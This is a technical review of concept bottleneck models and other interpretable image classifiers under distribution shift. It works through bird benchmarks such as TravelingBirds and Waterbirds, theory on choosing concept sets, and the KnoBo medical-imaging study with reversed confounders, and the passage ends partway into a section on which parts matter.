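# Interpretable-by-design bottlenecks under distribution shift

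## What readable bottlenecks are and how distribution shift is tested

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine-learning model whose predictions all pass through a part that a person can read. In an image classifier, this part may be a layer of named concepts such as "yellow breast" and "black cap", a short list of weighted features, or a set of example patches from training photographs. Most image classifiers lack such a part. They use a large pretrained network, called the backbone, to turn an image into a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, and a last layer then combines all of these features into a label. Such a model is called dense, and its individual features need not mean anything to a person.

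Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people use it on. For example, a classifier trained on sharp daylight photographs of birds faces a shift when its camera lens gets wet. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, sort shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the relation between input and label stays the same. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct label. This sense of "concept" is unrelated to the named concepts in a bottleneck. Research on bottlenecks deals mostly with changed inputs, such as a blurred photograph of a heron, where the correct label stays the same. Test data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from a different one are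 out-of-distribution, or OOD.

Does making a model's predictions pass through a readable part increase or reduce the accuracy it loses under distribution shift? When the model fails, does the readable part help a person notice sooner and find out why?

### One bird through a concept bottleneck

The best-studied readable model is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which scores named concepts and then predicts the label from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form, though systems that recognised faces and animals through hand-chosen attributes go back at least to 2009. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than a hundred CBM papers and found that over 80% used only images.

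A CBM has three parts in sequence. The backbone turns the image x into features. The concept layer turns the features into concept scores c, one number per concept. The label head, usually a single linear layer, turns the scores into a label y. Koh and colleagues write the model as y = f(g(x)), where g is the backbone and concept layer together and f is the label head, so the image can affect the label only through c.

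In this example, which uses invented numbers, a toy CBM with three concepts and two species classifies a photograph of an American goldfinch, a yellow bird with a black cap. The backbone produces 512 features. For each concept, the concept layer multiplies the features by that concept's 512 weights, adds up the products and squashes the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The scores are 0.9 for yellow breast, 0.8 for black cap and 0.1 for hooked beak. The label head has one weight for each pair of concept and species. For goldfinch the weights are 2, 3 and −1, which gives 1.8 + 2.4 − 0.1 = 4.1. For yellow warbler, a yellow bird without a cap, they are 3, −2 and −1, which gives 2.7 − 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.0. The model predicts goldfinch, and a reader can see from the sums that the black cap decided it, because it added 2.4 to the goldfinch total and took 1.6 from the warbler total.

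If a shadow on the bird's head lowers the black-cap score to 0.1, goldfinch scores 2.0 and warbler 2.4, so the model wrongly predicts warbler. A birdwatcher who reads the three concept scores can see which one is wrong and change it to the correct value, 1. Goldfinch then scores 4.7 and warbler 0.6. Replacing a concept score in this way is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowed joints. Correcting only two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

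The concept bottleneck models were trained in three ways, and the choice affects what the concept scores mean. Independent training fits the concept layer to human concept labels and separately fits the label head to those same true concept labels, so the head receives predicted scores only at test time. Sequential training fits the concept layer first, then fits the head to the scores that layer produces, including its mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. With λ near zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary dense network whose "concepts" have no particular meaning, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential model.

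On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs, compared with about 24% for the independent and sequential models and 17.5% for a standard network. Joint training may shift the concepts towards whatever helps predict the label, which improves accuracy but can distort the concepts. On the X-rays, a joint model with λ as low as 0.01 got slightly worse when the experimenters replaced its concept scores with the true ones. The independent model had the lowest error once they had corrected all ten concepts, as expected, since its head had learned from true values.

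### Where the concepts come from

Human labels were the original source of concepts for these bottlenecks. CUB has 11,788 bird photographs, and Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes of beak, wing and plumage. The raw labels are noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow is labeled that way, whatever its photograph shows. Few datasets have this much annotation, and most later work tries to do without it.

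The usual substitute for human concept labels is CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks trained on captioned images to place a picture and a matching phrase close together in one vector space. The closeness of an image to the phrase "black cap" can serve as a concept score. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from a frozen backbone and give each concept a direction in its feature space. They find the direction either by fitting a linear boundary between 50 images that show the concept and 50 that do not, or by using CLIP's text encoder. For the text encoder, they take concept words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that cats have whiskers. The concept score measures how far the image's features extend along the concept's direction.

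A language model can write the list instead. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for each class's most important features, things often seen near it and its broader categories. They removed long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too close to a class name and concepts with low CLIP scores on the training images. They then trained a linear concept layer, which can sit on any backbone, to produce scores that correlate with CLIP's, and dropped any concepts it could not reproduce well. This left 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) built a similar model with whole GPT-3 sentences as concepts.

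Concepts can also come from the training images. *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) uses a segmentation model to cut these images into regions, groups the crops by their CLIP features (usually into 2,048 clusters) and takes the centre of each cluster as a concept. It then names each cluster with the nearest common English word in CLIP's embedding space, though that word may not fit.

### Sparse heads, missing concepts and leakage

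A label head with 4,505 weights per class is too large for a person to read. A sparse linear head limits each class to a few nonzero weights; Oikarinen and colleagues kept 25 to 35. The same restriction works on raw backbone features, without any concepts.

A concept set is complete if it contains all the information in the image that helps predict the label. The toy set above is complete enough for goldfinches and warblers, but it could not separate two species that differ only in leg colour. In practice, people rarely know whether their set is complete, and a poor one lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues got 52.0% accuracy with 170 labelled concepts, compared with 70.1% for the original model.

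Their remedy was a bypass, a second linear layer that runs straight from the features to the label, around the named concepts, and corrects what the concepts get wrong. Accuracy rose to 68.0%. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that with a bypass, a person can no longer correct one concept cleanly, because the bypass may carry the same information. Bypasses also have problems on shifted inputs.

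Leakage has a similar effect, but is unintentional. The concept scores give the head information about the label beyond what the concept names describe. For example, the difference between two birds' black-cap scores of 0.83 and 0.79 may encode something about the background, and a head trained on thousands of such scores can use that difference.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that when the concept layer and the head are both linear, their weight matrices multiply into one, so the CBM amounts to a dense linear classifier on the backbone's features. They gave a linear CBM random strings of letters as concepts, and it still scored above 85% on a 100-class portion of ImageNet. When the concept layer included a nonlinear step, however, irrelevant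 concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) also got competitive accuracy from random concept directions, and proved that under certain assumptions a head can rebuild the backbone's features exactly from enough of them.

The word "bottleneck" can be misleading. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) compute 4,589 concept scores from 512 CLIP features in two of their ImageNet models, so the readable layer is about nine times as wide as its input. A sparse head can narrow this channel, but the concept layer doesn't necessarily do so by itself.

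### Four kinds of shift and their benchmarks

Corruption is damage to an input that leaves its true label unchanged, such as sensor noise in a photo of a goldfinch. The standard test is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. The paper asks researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a model handles damage it was not trained on. The meaning of a result depends heavily on severity. In *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C with CLIP, Gaussian noise visibly lowers accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4, and the experiments leave out severity 5 because it alters the images too drastically.

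A spurious correlation is a link between the label and an irrelevant feature of the input that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. A test can reverse the correlation, for example by showing ducks in a forest to a model that has nearly always seen them on water. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds benchmark for such tests by pasting birds from CUB onto photographs of land and water. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test data with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training data, but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. This second figure, called worst-group accuracy, is the one to look for in work on Waterbirds. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally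 Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the benchmark mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds.

A different test uses new combinations of known attributes. For example, a model trained on many blue birds and many cardinals might be tested on a blue cardinal. Each attribute is familiar and no background cue has become misleading, but the attributes have never occurred together. MetaShift, which Weixin Liang and James Zou published in 2022, groups natural photographs by object and surroundings, so researchers can train on cats in some settings and test on cats in others. Because it recombines objects with contexts and doesn't change the objects' own attributes, it is a fairly loose test of whether a concept layer has learned "blue" separately from "jay".

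The last kind of shift is a change of source, such as a different hospital. WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes tissue slides where models are trained on some hospitals and tested on another. These shifts are the closest to real use, but they are also the hardest to interpret because stains, scanners and patients all change together.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues took a backbone trained on one collection of skin images, HAM10000, and tested it on another, ISIC. They measured performance as AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HAM10000, a bottleneck of eight concepts scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original model. On ISIC, it scored 0.736, compared with 0.821 for the baseline. They describe the ISIC result as a match, which seems generous given the gap of 0.085. They also fitted the ISIC baseline as a new linear classifier on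 top of the backbone, so the comparison mostly tests how well features and concepts transfer, and is weaker evidence of how a finished model would perform at a new clinic.

### What a fair comparison needs

A CBM and the linear probe it is compared with should use the same backbone. Tapli and colleagues trained a linear probe (a dense linear classifier on a frozen backbone's features) on two backbones. On the 100-class portion of ImageNet, it scored 91.3% with ResNet-50, an older network, and 96.6% with the newer Perception Encoder. Their best CBMs scored 90.1% and 96.1% on the same backbones. The CBM on Perception Encoder beat the probe on ResNet-50 by 4.8 points, but that whole gain comes from the backbone rather than the concepts.

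The linear probe is the natural baseline because it uses the same features as the CBM and lacks only the readable layer. Zhang and colleagues report it alongside zero-shot CLIP, which needs no training and picks the class name closest to the image. When researchers train a CBM end to end, as Koh and colleagues did, the equivalent baseline is the same network trained without concept supervision.

Fewer papers report a further baseline, a sparse head on the raw features, which is needed to tell whether a loss in accuracy comes from the concepts or from the sparsity. Oikarinen and colleagues report it for undamaged test images. On ImageNet, the dense model scored 76.1%, a sparse head on the same features 74.4% and the label-free CBM 72.0%, so sparsity and concepts each lowered accuracy by about two points. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 70.1%, 58.3% and 65.1%, so a sparse head did much better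 on the concepts than on the raw features. The same comparison would be worth making on shifted data.

Which model looks more robust can depend on whether we measure accuracy on shifted data or the share of in-distribution accuracy retained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear probe classifies 90% of ordinary images and 60% of corrupted ones correctly, while a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on the same backbone gets 70% and 55%. The CBM retains 79% of its in-distribution accuracy and the probe only 67%, but the probe is still right more often on corrupted images, so it is the better choice for classifying them. The share retained helps show how gracefully a model degrades, but it can make weak models look good, since even a classifier that guesses at random retains all of its accuracy.

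The two measures can also give different results on real data. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, from 2012, with its successor ResNet-50. Error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% on clean images and by about a quarter on corrupted images, but the extra error that corruption added hardly changed. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images mainly because it did better on all images. A comparison of bottlenecks therefore needs both the absolute OOD accuracy and the share of accuracy retained.

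### Why a bottleneck might help, and why it might hurt

The main argument for readable bottlenecks under distribution shift is that they should rely less on spurious correlations. If every goldfinch in the training set stands in a meadow, meadow predicts goldfinch, and a dense model is likely to use it. But "yellow breast" occurs in a dozen species against a dozen backgrounds, so meadow predicts it poorly. A concept layer trained on many species is therefore less likely to rely on the background, and the label head receives only the concepts as input. Koh and colleagues make this argument but caution that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to produce a more robust model. Robustness depends on the concepts and on the shift. Readable parts also let a person repair the model, for example by deleting "meadow" if it appears among the concepts for goldfinch.

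The argument gives little reason to expect robustness to noise or blur. Knab and colleagues observe that sensitivity to damaged inputs comes largely from the backbone. A CBM on a frozen backbone starts from the same damaged features as the probe.

The concept layer is itself a learned model and can take its own shortcuts. Knab and colleagues give the example of an "outdoors" concept that actually responds to grass. Post-hoc models may face distribution shift even before deployment, because people often learn the concept directions on one dataset and use them on another. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting concept error. The limit is the sum of the error on the original concept dataset, half a measure of how far apart the two datasets are, and terms for sample size and for how well any single concept detector could perform on both. Their practical check is to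 train a simple classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If it succeeds easily, the concept scores are less trustworthy.

A narrow bottleneck also discards evidence the model could fall back on. When the shadow hid the goldfinch's cap, the toy CBM had two concepts left, and neither favoured the goldfinch. A dense model could still have used the wing bars or beak shape. Leakage adds to the problem because the head may come to depend on unnamed information in the scores, and nobody can say in advance which shifts will disturb that information.

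If a linear CBM is little more than a linear probe, distribution shift may affect the two in much the same way, apart from differences due to sparsity and training details.

Knab and colleagues count diagnosis among the chief advantages of CBMs, because a user can check separately whether the concept scores were wrong or whether the head drew the wrong conclusion from correct ones. The birdwatcher did this with the shaded cap, but already knew that something was wrong. Zhang and colleagues stress that a CBM with a corrupted input still returns a label and a list of concepts to justify it, so a user who trusts the list may act on a wrong answer without noticing.

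## Birds on swapped backgrounds

The claim that concept bottlenecks resist distribution shift goes back to a short experiment in the 2020 paper on CBMs. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether a bottleneck relies less on misleading backgrounds than an ordinary network does, so they made a variant of CUB called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a large collection of scenes sorted by type. For the training set, they randomly assigned each of the 200 species its own type of scene. They then shuffled the pairings for the test set, so black-billed cuckoos appear on forest paths in training and in coffee shops in testing.

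TravelingBirds is a harsher test than Waterbirds, which has only two classes and includes a few training birds on the "wrong" background. In TravelingBirds, the background identifies the species in every training image, but each test image places the bird on a different species' training background. A classifier that relied only on backgrounds would therefore label every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly.

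The experiment compared a standard network, which predicts the species directly, with joint, sequential and independent CBMs. The table shows their errors on TravelingBirds next to those of the same four designs trained and tested on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Label error, ordinary CUB | Label error, swapped backgrounds | Concept error, ordinary CUB | Concept error, swapped backgrounds |
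|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

All three CBMs beat the standard network on swapped backgrounds by at least 13 points, after losing to it by 2 to 7 points on ordinary photographs. They therefore led in absolute accuracy as well as in the share retained, but even the best of them misclassified almost half the birds. The results don't include an error rate for birds on their training backgrounds, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy each model lost to the swap. The ordinary-CUB columns are only a rough substitute, because those models were trained on different pictures. The standard network still got 37% of the birds right when every background was associated with another species, so it had also learned a good deal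 about birds.

With 112 concepts, a concept error of 7% means about eight wrong scores per bird, up from about four. A low error is also easy to achieve when absent labels outnumber present ones by roughly nine to one for the average concept. In the independent model, the damage must have started in the concept layer, because the label head was trained only on true concept labels and could not have learned the backgrounds.

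Koh and colleagues called this a toy experiment. They said the result depends on the label correlating more strongly with the misleading feature than the concepts do, which TravelingBirds guarantees by design. The benchmark is still used as a test, including in *AIM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classifiers that learn to mask parts of their input.

### Why sharing a concept weakens the shortcut

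Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to concepts that many species share, because these concepts appear on many backgrounds and no single background predicts them well.

A hypothetical dataset shows how large this effect can be. It has 200 species with equally many photographs, each species has its own scene, and 60 species, including the black-billed cuckoo, have a white breast. The cuckoo's scene is a forest path, so a forest path appears in 0.5% of the images, while a white breast appears in 30%. Every bird on a forest path is a cuckoo, so both appear together in 0.5%. Their covariance is 0.005 − 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0035. Dividing by their standard deviations, 0.071 and 0.458, gives a correlation of about 0.11, whereas the correlation between the forest path and the label "cuckoo" is 1.

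For a species without a white breast, the correlation between its scene and the concept is about −0.05. Rarer concepts are less protected because they correlate more strongly with the scenes of the species that have them. Koh and colleagues kept only concepts that hold for at least ten species. If a concept holds for exactly ten, its correlation with each of those species' scenes is about 0.31.

But this calculation uses one scene at a time, and a neural network can combine them. The sum of the 60 indicators for the scenes of the white-breasted species is 1 if the bird is in any of those scenes, such as a forest path or an aircraft carrier, and 0 otherwise. This sum correlates perfectly with the concept label, because the majority vote described earlier gives all birds of a species the same concept labels. In the training set, then, the scene determines the species and therefore all 112 concepts.

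Sharing concepts across species makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. To predict "white breast" from the background, the concept layer has to learn 60 scenes, whereas the breast itself is one patch of colour, so the layer should favour the breast when it is visible. But the concepts can share scene features. Once the backbone has features for the 200 scenes, each concept is just a different sum of them. The doubled concept error on TravelingBirds is consistent with a concept layer that relies partly on the bird and partly on the scene, though the experiment did not separate the two.

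The same weakness exists without any pasted backgrounds. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model that recognises the species can reach 100% concept accuracy with a lookup table, without checking any attribute in the image. They also compared the per-species labels with what annotators had marked in each photograph. The two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, because a leg may be out of view, the sexes may differ in plumage, or the annotator may have made a mistake. The CBMs in the table reach about 97% concept accuracy on ordinary CUB. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get that far above 82% only by using cues to the species as a whole. The scene in TravelingBirds is a perfect cue to the species.

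Labelling each photograph separately would break the perfect link between scene and concept, giving a model more reason to examine the bird. But the 82% agreement suggests that the shortcut, a lookup from scene to typical concepts, would still match about four labels in five.

### A rerun with fewer concepts

The 2020 experiment used all 112 concepts, which together identify every species. Few real concept sets are so complete. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with both the full set and an incomplete set of 22 concepts, covering seven randomly chosen groups such as bill shape, breast colour and tail pattern. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 backbone and compared several newer designs with the original CBM.

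Some of these designs include a bypass. A hybrid CBM adds unnamed units, here 50, to the named concepts. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of one number, which leaves room for other information about the image. IntCEM is a CEM trained with interventions, and MixCEM, proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, shrinks its bypass when its concept predictions are uncertain. ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count it among the designs that can pass extra information to the label head, but it also uses learned vectors that are the same for every image.

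With the complete set and no interventions, ProbCBM was the most accurate model on swapped backgrounds in the main comparison, ahead of MixCEM, which beat IntCEM. In the extended results, the original CBM and the hybrid CBM also beat MixCEM. The paper plots these accuracies as curves and does not rank ProbCBM against the other two in its text, so the safest reading is that several older designs beat the newer MixCEM. The discussion compares bottlenecks only with one another, not with a dense network, so it does not retest the main claim of 2020.

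Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that vectors shared by all images block information unrelated to the concepts, such as the background, and so push the model towards features that also hold for unusual birds. The original CBM fits this explanation, and ProbCBM fits it to the extent that it relies on its shared vectors. The hybrid CBM doesn't fit, because its 50 unnamed units could carry information about the scene directly to the label head. ProbCBM also differs in training its concept layer before its label predictor, as a sequential CBM does. That alone is unlikely to explain its lead, because the sequential model did no better than the joint one in 2020.

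With 22 concepts, the ranking changed, and MixCEM had the highest accuracy on swapped backgrounds, with or without interventions. A strict bottleneck loses a lot of accuracy when its concept set is incomplete, even without a distribution shift. On ordinary CUB, going from 112 concepts to 22 lowered the original CBM's accuracy from 71.0% to 56.5%, but CEM's only from 76.7% to 74.4%. A model with few concepts needs a bypass to tell similar species apart, but in TravelingBirds the bypass can also carry information about the background.

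Human corrections did not always make up for this. When the experimenters replaced all 22 concept scores with the true values, MixCEM beat IntCEM by more than ten points on swapped backgrounds. They also trained a small network that received only the corrected concepts, as a baseline that any model should at least match after the same corrections. Only MixCEM and IntCEM consistently beat this baseline across the complete and incomplete versions of TravelingBirds.

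In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues passed the same test birds through a CEM twice, once in the original CUB photograph and once on a TravelingBirds background, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of concept vectors. The vectors changed considerably. This does not prove that the model misjudged the concepts, because a vector can change without changing the concept score computed from it. But the label head of a CEM receives the vectors, so background information in them can affect the prediction even when the concept scores are correct. Cai and colleagues propose separating out the background information during training, and report that their version outperforms the other models they tested, especially on shifted backgrounds.

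### When a well-chosen concept set should help

Koh and colleagues cautioned that robustness depends on the choice of concepts, but gave no rule for choosing them. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, derive one for a simple case. Their inputs are feature vectors of the kind CLIP produces, with d dimensions. Each concept is a direction in that space, the label is an exact linear function of the features, and the label head is linear and minimises squared error. They also assume that the inputs spread equally in all directions. With n training examples and k concepts, the expected error R_C of the concept model relates to the error R_B of a linear model on the full features as follows:

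R_C = [1 − n(d − k) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] × R_B + n[1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] × ε

The quantity ε measures how much of the true labelling rule lies outside the directions that the concepts cover, and it is zero for a complete set. With 512 dimensions, 100 concepts and 200 examples, the formula becomes R_C = 0.69 × R_B + 0.63 × ε. A complete set therefore cuts the error by about 31%, but this advantage is gone once ε reaches half of R_B. The best set has few concepts but still covers the directions that matter for the labelling rule.

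This first theorem concerns learning from few examples, not distribution shift. It assumes that inputs spread equally in all directions, which a strong spurious correlation in the training set would violate. The second theorem covers confounders, which are features such as "indoors" that influence both the image and the label in the training data. It treats each confounder as a direction too. For a classifier that uses one concept, the systematic error in the fitted weights is proportional to the length (norm) of the vector of inner products between the concept and the confounders. The error vanishes only if the concept is at right angles to all the confounders. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that a few concepts unrelated to the confounders should reduce the harm, if the model can detect these concepts reliably. Noise in one concept's score also distorts the weights of the other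 concepts.

The theorem takes the concept directions as given, which is reasonable when they come from CLIP's text encoder. The CBMs in TravelingBirds learned theirs from images in which the scene determined every concept. A direction learned this way can partly encode the background, even if the word "breast" is unrelated to coffee shops, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover that experiment.

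Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their account on MetaShift, with CLIP features and concepts from GPT-4. One task was to tell cats from dogs when most training cats were indoors and most training dogs outdoors. They checked by hand that no concept described the surroundings, but the concepts were still not at right angles to "indoor" and "outdoor". Their average projection onto those two was 0.80, about half the average similarity among the concepts themselves. The concept model beat a linear classifier on the plain CLIP features, by a margin that grew as the training set became more lopsided. The TravelingBirds experiments lack this comparison with a linear probe.

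In twelve further tests, such as recognising dogs next to shelves after training on dogs in boats, the concept model scored higher every time, usually by more than ten points and in some cases by more than fifty. These gaps are harder to interpret because each test used images from only one of the two classes. A model that always answered "dog" would score 100% on the dog images, so part of the gain could come from a general tendency to predict the tested class.

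In Waterbirds, the background is the confounder. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) compares bottlenecks whose concepts describe both birds and backgrounds with versions limited to one or the other. Retraining with only bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy by about 13 points for a linear CBM and by 6 to 10 points for the paper's own design. Retraining with only background concepts lowered it by roughly 7 to 12 points, while accuracy on the common combinations of bird and background hardly changed. Deleting the background weights without retraining raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 40 points, but it lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water by 53, because the label head had relied on the water to recognise waterbirds.

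## Medical images with reversed confounders

In medical images, the hospital can be a confounder. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. Images from one hospital look pink, while those from another look more purple because the lab equipment differs. If the first hospital mostly runs preventive check-ups and the second mostly treats cancer, purple predicts cancer. A classifier can then do well by relying on color, but it would probably fail on images from other hospitals.

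*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a concept bottleneck built from medical literature could resist nearly the most severe version of this problem. The model is called a Knowledge-enhanced Bottleneck, or KnoBo.

### Ten tasks

Five of the tasks use chest X-rays and five use images of skin lesions. Each task has two classes and a confounder with two values. In the X-ray task where sex is the confounder, for example, all training images of one condition come from men and all those of the other come from women. The test set reverses the pairing.

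In the X-ray tasks, a model distinguishes either atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) from effusion (fluid around the lung), or X-rays with findings from those without. The confounders are sex, age (30 or under versus 60 or over), race (white versus Black), position (standing versus lying down) and source archive (NIH-CXR versus CheXpert). In the skin tasks, a model classifies lesions as benign or malignant. The confounders are sex, age (30 or under versus 70 or over), body site (head versus limbs), skin colour (the lightest type on the Fitzpatrick scale versus three darker ones) and hospital (Barcelona versus Vienna). The training sets are small, with 1,800 to 5,000 images.

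As in TravelingBirds, a model that relies only on the confounder gets every training image right and every reversed image wrong. The two classes are balanced at test time, so guessing scores 50%, and a score far below that means the model still relies on the confounder it learned in training.

The drop in accuracy when the confounder is reversed is roughly the share of images that a model classifies by the confounder. Suppose a model goes by the confounder on 60% of images and diagnoses the other 40% from signs of disease, with 85% accuracy. It scores 60 + 34 = 94% on images with the training pairing and 34% on reversed ones, a drop of 60 points. Real models combine cues within a single image, so this is only a guide. The mean of the two scores, here 64%, is the accuracy on an even mix of both pairings, where the confounder gives no information about the disease.

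### How KnoBo works

KnoBo's concepts are yes/no questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The system starts by searching 5.5 million articles from PubMed, the biomedical literature database, for the class names. GPT-4 reads the ten best matches for each query and turns them into questions that can be answered by looking at the image. The questions must not name the disease. Each new question is then used as a query, and this repeats until there are about 200 questions. Yang and colleagues kept the 150 that a classifier could answer most accurately.

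The next step is to train one classifier per concept on images from outside the ten tasks. For X-rays, these come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 images with doctors' reports. For each concept, the system picks the 1,000 reports whose wording is closest to it and 1,000 at random. The language model Flan-T5 then judges whether each report implies the concept, and a logistic regression on the backbone's features learns to predict those judgments from the image alone. No comparable reports exist for skin lesions, so GPT-4V wrote captions for 56,590 images.

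This step is the main difference from the 2020 bird experiment, where the concept layer was trained on the same images whose backgrounds indicated the class. KnoBo's classifiers are not trained on the confounded images. MIMIC-CXR may have confounders of its own, but they were not deliberately matched to the ten tasks.

Only the label head learns from the confounded images. It is linear, and its loss has two terms:

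L = L_CE + (1 / (N × N_C)) × Σ |tanh(w) − s|

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss for classification, N is the number of classes, and N_C is the number of concepts. The sum runs over every class-concept pair, w is the head's weight for that pair, and s is +1 or −1. A language model sets s in advance, according to whether the concept should count for or against the class. The tanh function maps each weight to between −1 and 1 so that it can be compared with s.

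If s is +1, a weight of 1 adds 0.24 to the sum, a weight of 0 adds 1 and a weight of −1 adds 1.76. The head can still learn a weight with the opposite sign to s, but only if it improves the fit to the training data enough to offset the larger penalty. Since s is never zero, the penalty also pushes every concept to count for or against every class, whereas a sparse head uses only a few concepts for each class.

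### Accuracy before and after the reversal

Yang and colleagues compared KnoBo with six other models, all with backbones pretrained on the same medical images. Two are dense networks, a ViT-L/14 and a DenseNet-121, fully fine-tuned on each task. The linear probe uses the frozen ViT. PCBM-h, the post-hoc CBM with a bypass, uses the same PubMed concepts as KnoBo. LaBo, the model from *Language in a Bottle*, here uses concepts written by GPT-4 and selected separately for each dataset. Language-shaped learning (LSL) fine-tunes the ViT on KnoBo's concept labels and then fits a linear probe, so it uses the same medical knowledge without a bottleneck.

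The table gives average accuracy in percent. The "ordinary" columns come from ten other datasets, five per image type, with random splits and no deliberate confounder.

| Model | X-ray, training pairing | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, training pairing | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Fine-tuned DenseNet | 93.2 | 20.9 | 66.0 | 90.6 | 50.3 | 71.0 |
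| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| PCBM-h | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| LSL | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

The fine-tuned ViT fails most severely when the confounder is the X-ray archive. Its accuracy falls from 99.9% with the training pairing to 0.1% after the reversal, because it had learned to recognise almost nothing but the archive.

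The paper's headline figure is a gain of 32.4 points on reversed images, averaged over X-rays and skin, but that is the lead over the fine-tuned ViT. The linear probe is the fairer baseline, and KnoBo's lead over it is 28 points on X-rays and 18 on skin. That is still a large effect, and it holds in absolute accuracy as well as in the share retained. (The skin figure may be slightly too low. KnoBo's scores on the five skin tasks average 71.9%, not the 70.5% in the paper's summary.)

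By the rough calculation above, the ViT, the probe and KnoBo would all diagnose X-rays with 84 to 87% accuracy when they ignore the confounder. KnoBo's advantage would then come almost entirely from following the confounder less often, on about 31% of images, compared with 65% for the probe and 80% for the ViT.

KnoBo still relies on the confounder in the age and position tasks, where it scores 38.8% and 45.3% on reversed X-rays, both worse than guessing. In these tasks, the concepts are probably correlated with the confounder. Older people have more visible changes in their chests whatever the diagnosis, and patients too ill to stand are likely to have other findings.

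On test images that keep the training pairing, KnoBo is 5.5 points less accurate than the linear probe for X-rays and 5.9 points less accurate for skin. Part of this loss comes from giving up a shortcut that works on those images. Accuracy on the ordinary datasets is a better measure of the bottleneck's own effect, and there KnoBo trails the probe by 0.7 points on X-rays and 4.7 on skin. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger skin gap to the machine-written captions, which are worse training data than doctors' reports.

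### Which parts matter

PCBM-h and LaBo also pass their predictions through named concepts, but they fail almost as badly as the linear probe. A layer of named concepts therefore gives little protection against reversed confounders by itself.

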